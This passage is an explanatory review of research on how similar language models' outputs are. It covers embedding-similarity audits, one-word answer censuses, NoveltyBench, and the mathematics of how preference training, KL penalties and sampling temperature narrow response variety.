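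The paper's most famous figure plots the responses to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and most of the points fell into a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues originally wrote that the responses formed just two primary clusters, but in an October 2026 revision they changed this to two "visually prominent regions" of the projection. The revised claim is weaker because responses that are far apart in the full embedding space can appear close together in two dimensions.

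Randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high, but most of those pairs answer different requests. In the revision, Jiang and colleagues also caution that the 0.1 to 0.2 range is only a reference for the scale.

### Comparing with different ideas instead of different questions

Both changes came after *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, an audit by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026). They mainly object that the random pairs are far too weak a baseline. One pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with an account of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison is with responses that answer the same request using different ideas, like the river and the thief.

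Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this from Jiang and colleagues' data, using responses from 43 models. For 50 requests, they had an algorithm group the responses by their embeddings, then compared responses from different groups. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses to each and assign every response one core idea, without using embeddings.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
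|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different groups by embedding | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, whether or not the ideas differ | – | 81% | 61% |

Different ideas therefore score about 0.70 to 0.72 when they answer the same request, and 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The lower figures are probably more accurate, because the algorithm may have split some ideas into two groups. Some pairs that share an idea would then be counted as different, which would raise the scores.

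Responses to the same request still pass 0.8 two to three times as often as responses with different ideas, so the effect is real. The ratio is rough, partly because the 61% comes from a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues note that ordinary sampling gives figures at least as high. Jiang and colleagues also describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but the caption of the chart it comes from refers to averages over sets of responses.

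Schaeffer and colleagues also replicated the original measurement. In new responses from 15 models, they found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model. But they dispute what such a number means, because an average near 0.8 could come from fifty mild rewordings of one idea, or from one dominant idea and a few others.

An acknowledged weakness of the audit itself is that its baseline of 0.70 to 0.72 was measured on text written by models. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, the baseline is too high, and some of the similarity attributed to answering the same question actually comes from that style. Style seems to add almost nothing across different topics, where two responses from the same model score 0.111 and two from different models score 0.109, but it could still matter when the topic is the same.

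Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that has no fixed threshold. For each request, they pooled all 1,250 responses, took the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models had produced them, which averaged about eight. If every model had its own distinctive answers, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 21.9 models. Eight is closer to one than to 21.9, but nobody knows what count 25 genuinely different writers would produce.

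### How many metaphors there are for time

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the claim about two clusters by having Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to. The 750 responses came from 15 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. There were also many rarer comparisons, including trains, glaciers, candles and calligraphers. (The shares total more than 100% because some responses contain several comparisons.) In 2,150 responses from Jiang and colleagues' models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

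So there weren't two clusters, but that is little evidence that the models are more inventive. Much of the tail of rare comparisons comes from 132 responses, mostly from five of the models, that offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appear only in those responses. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of comparisons is 6.23 for the full set and 1.86 for these 617 responses.

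Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the responses are concentrated. The shape of the distribution matters to them because the rarer metaphors do appear under the plain prompt, so a different prompt might bring out more of them. They also found that time is an extreme example, with the highest similarity within each model of the twelve topics they had chosen in advance, which included love, travel and the internet. In a separate labelling of all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that could be classified.

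### People answering the same requests

People might favour the metaphor of time as a river as heavily as models do, since it is an old one that Schaeffer and colleagues trace back to Heraclitus. Testing this requires human responses to the same prompts, which Jiang and colleagues did not collect. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot with three prompts, but left it out of their results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

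*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares model and human responses to the same prompts, across 23 models and 13 languages. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for human responses. The difference was statistically significant in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. Most pairs of different models were also more alike than pairs of people. Basque was the only language in which human responses were more alike than the models'.

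This is good evidence that models' responses are more alike than people's, and it fills the largest gap in the original case. It doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from the ideas rather than the style. Two people who both choose the river will write about it in their own styles, which could lower the embedding similarity. The human figure of 0.657 can't be compared directly with the audit's 0.70 unless the prompts and the embedding model match. If chatbots wrote some of the supposedly human responses, the true difference is probably larger.

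Another way to compare models with people is to measure a single property of the text. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, did this with book reviews, using 742 books and ten reviews of each from the website Goodreads. They used software to classify every review as positive or negative. The average for the human reviews of a book ranged from 0 (all negative) to 1 (all positive). For reviews by Llama-2-chat, an older model from Meta, it was mostly above 0.85. Goodreads reviewers choose which books to review and aren't responding to a prompt, so the comparison is imperfect, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

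### One-word answers

Researchers can compare one-word answers by exact match, without embeddings or a judge. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools, and rose 92% for flowers. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

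The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause the similarity, since oak was still the first answer in 95% of replies without it. Names are an exception. When asked for a painter, models mostly answered "Picasso" with the limit and led with Vincent van Gogh without it.

These percentages pool all the models, so they combine agreement between models with repetition by each one. Some models repeat themselves much more than others. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while its later v3.2 did so in only 7. A model can also repeat an unusual answer. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while the usual answer was cheddar. Someone who saw only one of those runs might think it more original than the other models.

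Parikh scores each model by the average surprisal of its answers. An answer's surprisal is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is its estimated probability among the answers of all the other models, so each extra bit means an answer is half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the most conventional answers, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the least conventional, at 5.30. Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. Of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 scored lower with it on, and the average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without.

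Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates in an older study who listed members of various categories, counting only each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that the studies share. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For example, 31% of students listed oak as their first tree, and 14% listed orange as their first fruit, but orange made up only 3 of 828 answers from models. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers varied among Japan, France, Canada and others.

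In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 for students. The comparison is inexact because the students were listing as many examples as they could, while the models gave one. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader sample of people would probably have given more varied answers. The census can't show whether stories or essays are equally concentrated, but its results don't depend on any embedding model, so the objections to the Artificial Hivemind results don't apply.

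### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which covers responses longer than one word, treats two responses as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with new character names but the same plot counts as a repeat. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix.

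The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which the researchers wrote 100 and took the rest from real conversations. Each model answers each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and the main score is the number of different responses among the ten. A further score, utility, also takes quality into account:

$$\text{utility}_{10} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the response differs from all the earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. The constant $p$, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another response. Ten different responses of quality 8 would score 8, while ten identical responses of that quality would score 1.79.

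| Model | Different responses out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest models in a family gave the most varied responses. Google's Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of the 20 models tested. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B gave more varied responses than Gemma but scored much lower on utility, which suggests that many of its responses were varied but not good.

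Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers as a group were more varied than those of most of the leading models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses that the paper prints. When asked to name a Fields Medal winner, the researchers named seven different people, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once. Zhang and colleagues expect that a more diverse group than eight people from one institution would have given more varied answers.

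However, the comparison is between eight people and one model, and the paper points out that any one of those people would probably recommend the same car every time. Whether a model should behave like one consistent adviser or like a crowd depends on the request. Rolls of a twenty-sided die should vary even when one person makes them all, but the five rolls printed for GPT-4o all fell between 13 and 17.

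*NoveltyBench* can't show how current models compare, because every entry on its website's leaderboard dates from March 2025. A table in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) includes NoveltyBench scores for several Claude 3 models but none for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The website's counts of different responses are also about one higher than those in the *NoveltyBench* paper for every model. The paper's counts are probably right, because Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a December 2025 rerun by a collection of AI tests hosted by the British government, got 2.62 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the website.

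### Whether newer models are more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked each model for original uses of everyday objects and also gave it Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. The average similarity between models from different companies rose from about 0.50 to over 0.60 for the objects, but only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68 for the requests. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show how much each model repeats itself.

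The trend may also depend on the measure. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of openly available models from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between different models fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result. But when they matched responses sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%, and models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Newer models seem to make the same general points but differ more in details and wording. In Parikh's census, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several of the newest Claude models became less so.

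The trend in Qiu and colleagues' data is clearer within a single model. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The comparison used models that anyone can download, and the largest commercial systems may have developed differently.

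## Why training concentrates a model on a few answers

Base models generally give more varied output than the assistants built from them. Post-training must therefore either narrow the response distribution or expose a bias towards a few answers that the base model already had, and researchers disagree about which. Some attribute the lower variety to the preferences of the people who rate responses, others attribute it to the mathematics of maximising a reward, and others think that base models strongly favour certain answers from the start.

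Post-training usually has up to three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on examples of good responses, still by predicting the next token. The second is preference training. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, where a program might give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

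### Raters who like what they know

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this concentration to the preferences of human raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes will therefore tend to pick the more conventional one. From thousands of such choices, the model learns this preference along with the raters' sounder judgments.

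To turn this into mathematics, they need a measure of how conventional a response is. They use the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives it, since a model that has learned to predict a huge body of text will give typical text a high probability. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

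Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters care only about quality.

The next step concerns what training does with this reward. A model that maximises reward alone may drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training then looks for the response distribution $\pi$ that maximises

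$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of that separation. This problem has a well-known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

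Now substitute the biased reward. The bias term becomes $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}} / \beta)$, which is just $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The noise is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels, leaving

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Among responses of equal quality, the first factor is the same, so only the power matters. Any positive $\alpha$ makes the power greater than 1, which increases the lead of the responses the base model already favoured. This is like sampling at a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$, except that it applies to whole responses instead of single tokens.

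Suppose the base model tells four equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6. Raising each probability to the sixth power and rescaling gives about 0.84, 0.15, 0.01 and 0.0002. The most likely joke was a third more likely than the second and is now 5.6 times as likely. The chance that two responses give the same joke rises from 0.30 to about 0.72, and the effective number of jokes falls from 3.6 to 1.6. The least likely joke goes from appearing once in ten responses to once in about 4,900.

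The raters' bias is the same in each of the trained rows below. Only the penalty changes.

| | Power | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.1 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.05 | 11 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 | 0.92 |

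### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of responses with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its lead in typicality went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

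They also checked four other sets of preference data against five base models. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of these sets, so the bias doesn't seem to be limited to human raters.

I̶t is harder to say how much of this is really bias.

Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer and better organised, and a base model will probably assign that one a higher probability. Raters who prefer it are judging well, but their preference would still contribute to the regression's estimate of $\alpha$.

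The estimate also doesn't match the formula. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, summed over its tokens, but the regression used the average per token. For responses of 100 tokens, the sum is 100 times the average, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the sum. With $\beta = 0.1$, the power would then be 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the chance that two coffee jokes match would rise only from 0.30 to 0.305. With a much weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.001$, the power would be 6.7 again. The data are good evidence of the bias and its direction, but they don't establish that it is strong enough to cause collapse by itself.

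### Collapse with unbiased raters

Perfectly fair ratings might not preserve variety either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same exact solution and use it to compare two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

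If the base model finds two responses equally likely, only the difference in their rewards affects which one the optimal model favors, and the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with that difference. A difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response 2.7 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.01. At 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is more than $10^{43}$. A gap of 0.1 between the scores of two poems may be little more than noise, but a model that reached this optimum would in practice never write the lower-scoring poem.

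When the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers to a maths problem, the second term is zero and the ratio stays the same as in the base model. A method that was 15 times as likely as another before training is still 15 times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Training can make a response with a higher reward more likely than one that the base model prefers. In one simulation, the base model gave a log-probability of −4.05 to a response with a reward of 0.75, and −5.95 to a response with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the two will be equally likely when $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13, and the model's preference did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. At 0.01, the higher-reward response would be about ten billion times as likely as the other. Keeping both in use would require a value of $\beta$ that suits this pair, but a developer has to choose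 the same value for all prompts.

Other researchers attribute more of the problem to the form of the penalty. The usual version, called reverse KL, averages over the new model's own responses. It therefore penalizes the new model heavily for giving responses that the base model would hardly ever give, and only lightly for abandoning ones that it would. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked other measures of divergence as a way to prevent the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues think that the choice between reverse and forward KL matters less than people assume. The standard illustration fits a curve with one hump to a shape with two, so the curve can match only one of them. They argue that a language model is flexible enough to fit both, and that if it ends up on one, the target has only one. They also derived the target for forward KL and found that it,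 too, leaves the base model's ratios unchanged when rewards are equal.

According to RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, training can be described as fitting a target only when the objective includes a KL penalty, which reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't always include. Without the penalty, a model maximizes expected reward by giving the highest-reward response every time. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them earns the same expected reward, so the objective doesn't determine which mixture the model will learn.

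Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learning process breaks such ties in favour of whichever response is already ahead. They study a simplified model that chooses among a few outcomes and adjusts its logits in the direction that raises the average reward. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$,

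$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, meaning its reward minus the current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so common outcomes get more reinforcement. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The update for the first is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and for the second it is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The first pulls away even though it is no better.

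In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a model trained with a standard method put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for exploring. Dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome led the model to cover all four.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their equation supports a weaker claim. In the example, the correct answers have an advantage only because the wrong answer keeps the average reward below 1. As the wrong answer disappears, their advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows down. If every answer had earned the same reward from the start, the probabilities would not have changed. Sinha and colleagues also predict that the gap between tied answers grows, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues predict that it stays constant. The difference comes from the penalty, which holds the ratio of the answers' probabilities at the base model's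 value if training runs to the optimum. Sinha and colleagues accept that a penalty opposes the drift, but object that it needs careful tuning.

### Possible is not the same as likely

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same exact solution. Juneja, Nathani and Wang trained one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, and they wanted the first to keep producing many kinds of error. If the starting model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too, because the exponential in the solution is always positive. They conclude that the first model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

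The proof that every response stays possible is correct, but a possible response can still be too rare for users to see. The fourth coffee joke has a probability of 0.0002, and a user would need about 3,400 responses for an even chance of seeing it. When one response is $10^{43}$ times as likely as another, nobody will ever see the less likely one. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if collapse required a response to become impossible, no model that uses a softmax would ever have collapsed. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that as the penalty weakens, the distribution concentrates near the responses with the highest reward.

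### Which stage costs the most variety

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's responses less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Later researchers have attributed the loss of variety to different stages of post-training, partly because they studied different models and tasks. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked one model, Olmo 3, from stage to stage. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI publishes a version of the model from the end of each stage.

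They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about values. The versions belong to three lines with one base model in common:

- Think, which reasons before it answers, learned in supervised fine-tuning from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct, which answers directly, started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
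- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no examples and no preference training.

Think and Instruct both used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt and measured variety as the average embedding distance (one minus cosine similarity) between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

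| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety before preference training began, most likely because of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. This stage trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its training responses, and responses from two related teachers would have been narrow. Instruct was trained from the narrowed Think model, and its broader examples restored about two-fifths of the variety Think had lost. DPO then removed much of the restored variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports the same interpretation.

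That 2026 study found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently make a model's output less varied, and that some fine-tuned models produce output that is more varied than the data they were trained on.

These results fit poorly with the idea that biased raters are the main direct cause. But the teachers were post-trained assistants, so Olmo 3 could have inherited low diversity that began with the raters used to train those assistants.

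These results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that maximising reward makes collapse inevitable. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, yet RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety and Think gained a little. The training may have been too short for the drift to go far. The kind of reward also mattered, since RL-Zero kept 99% of its variety when rewarded for following instructions about format and 88% when rewarded for code that passed tests. Reinforcement learning sometimes had a larger effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

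The models lose variety in their ideas, not in their vocabulary. When they wrote stories, the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, an embedding-based version of the effective number fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

Losing some of the variety was an improvement, because the base model gave more wrong answers, and wrong answers differ from one another in many ways. It answered 56% of the GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, while Think answered 93%. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring the variety among correct answers alone. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% in maths, 38% on one set of programming tasks, and under 10% on another.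 This method doesn't work for stories, which have no correct answer. A language model acting as judge preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though such a judge may also favour typical text.

Turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore the variety, and it made the answers to hard problems much less accurate. Parikh's census found that models gave less conventional answers with reasoning off. The two results are compatible because Parikh compared each model's answers with those of other models, so a model that kept repeating one unusual answer would still count as less conventional.

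The comparison is limited because all 13 models come from one family and are the same size, and because Think and Instruct differ in their starting points as well as their data. Karouzos and colleagues claim only that where the collapse occurs varies with the data. Showing that the data causes this variation would require an experiment that changed the data alone.

### Favourites that the base model already has

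Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, accept that variety falls at the first stage of fine-tuning, but think that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences from the original training. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to Olmo 3 and to Tülu 3, another open family, after each stage. For most requests, the responses already had an average similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages added only a little. A score of 0.7 is weak evidence, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses with different ideas score about the same. The ranking of requests by similarity is more informative, and it changed little between supervised fine-tuning and each later stage, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.99.

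To test what fine-tuning can add, researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the comparisons they expected for those topics. The model still developed a clear favourite metaphor for each of four topics. It can't have copied these favourites from the new examples, so they must come from the base model.

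They then added one metaphor per topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the comparison that was already the most common, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of responses, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison appeared in 1% to 12%. Deliberately odd comparisons with food had no effect. After training on "Time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its responses.

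The results from Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model learns some favourites much more easily than others. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but can't introduce one. That is too strong, because the odd comparison for time did take hold once the training set contained five to seven copies of it, which is still under 1% of the examples.

One of their tests involved no training. The researchers gave the base models the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the models completed it in many ways, including comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Completions on other topics were less concentrated, and the most common comparison made up 16% to 56% of them. The variety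 of a base model's output therefore depends on the prompt. The model can continue an ordinary document in the style of many different writers, but a few cheerful words suggest a helpful assistant, and the completions it produces in that style are much less varied.

This doesn't prove that the narrowness comes from human writing, because web text now includes a lot of chatbot output, and a base model trained on it may have learned how existing assistants talk. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge. They didn't examine the training text itself, though a preliminary check found that how often a comparison occurs in that text doesn't predict which one the model favours. The favourite also sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant, so post-training does more than strengthen the base model's first choice.

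### Where the lighthouse keeper came from

Elias and the lighthouse are a good test of these explanations because Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data of one of their four models, a version of Olmo 3. The table gives occurrences per million words in the stories from all four models, in 2,700 contemporary novels, and in the fiction from Olmo 3's training data.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in original training | Fiction in post-training |
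|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

At least one of these eleven words appears in 88.3% of the generated stories, but in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, or about 4%. The words are even less common in the original training text, so the models do not simply reproduce the frequencies in their training text.

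The share rises through post-training, from 3.0% of the stories in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. In one set of prompts with several constraints to follow, it is 20.4%. Elara is the more common of the two names in the post-training fiction and also the name that Olmo uses most distinctively, which is a further hint that this data matters.

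Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models may write about clockmakers and lighthouses because they learn to avoid other material in the post-training stories. Many of those stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult content. Hamilton and Mimno leave this question for future work. For preference pairs, they counted only the accepted story, so we can't tell from their figures whether raters chose lighthouse stories over others. Counting the rejected stories would be an easy way to find out.

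The simplest form of the typicality argument can explain this case only if the name was already the base model's most likely choice. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so if quality is equal, the most likely answer should stay the same. That seems unlikely for a name that occurs four times per million words in fiction, but word counts don't measure how likely the name is after a request for a story. As with the metaphors, a rare word may be very likely when an assistant is answering a user.

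Sharpening can also turn a small minority into a large majority if the rest of the probability is spread over many alternatives. Suppose one kind of story has a probability of 4%, and 960 other kinds have 0.1% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling gives the first kind 62.5% of the total, and cubing them gives it 98.5%. The real lighthouse stories are less uniform than this, and Hamilton and Mimno found them scattered among many topics. Even so, a theme can come to dominate the output without being common in the training data, as long as it is more common than any other single theme.

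Several of these explanations can therefore be true at once. The base model already ranks the things an assistant might say. Fine-tuning on other assistants' responses makes the model use that ranking and can move new answers to the top. Preference training and rewards then widen the gap between the top answers and the rest. Researchers still disagree about how much each step contributes, and the answer probably differs between models. In Olmo 3, the same preference method removed 23% of the base model's variety in one line of models and 4% in the other. Zhang and colleagues infer that much of the base model's variety remains and that a suitable prompt can recover it, such as one that asks for several responses with their probabilities. Karouzos and colleagues think that nothing done after training can fully make up the loss.

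## Why more randomness in sampling brings few new ideas

Raising the temperature, which is often recommended to people who keep getting the same answer from a model, flattens the probabilities for every token in the response. A setting high enough to weaken a strong favourite at one point usually makes the text incoherent elsewhere. With short answers, even a large increase may have little effect. Gemini's choice of the best album ever, for example, hardly changed between temperatures of 0.8 and 2.0.

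### One setting for every word

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives real token probabilities for two unfinished sentences. One explains how a rainbow forms and stops just before naming what is refracted, reflected and dispersed, so the next word is almost certainly "light". The other, from a fantasy story, stops at "The battle that ensued", which many words could follow.

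| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow: "light" | 98.3% | 34.4% |
| Rainbow: "sunlight" | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| Rainbow: "water" | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Battle: "was" | 70.3% | 11.9% |
| Battle: "lasted" | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| Battle: "between" | 6.2% | 5.3% |

The paper lists six tokens for the rainbow. At a temperature of 3, their probabilities add up to only 54%, so nearly half of all draws would continue the sentence with other words, and most of those words would be wrong.

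In the rainbow example, the probability should peak sharply because only a word or two would be correct. Many words could follow "Time is a", and the peak at "river" is just a habit the model picked up in training. Both peaks look the same in the logits, so raising the temperature flattens them equally.

An invented example shows what happens at milder settings. Suppose that after "Time is a" the model gives "river" a probability of 97.9%, gives four good alternatives 0.5% each, and splits the last 0.1% equally among 50,000 tokens that would make no sense. Elsewhere in the response the choice is open, and twenty equally good words share 99.9% while the same 50,000 tokens share the rest.

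| Temperature | "River" | Four alternatives together | Nonsense after "Time is a" | Nonsense at the open choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
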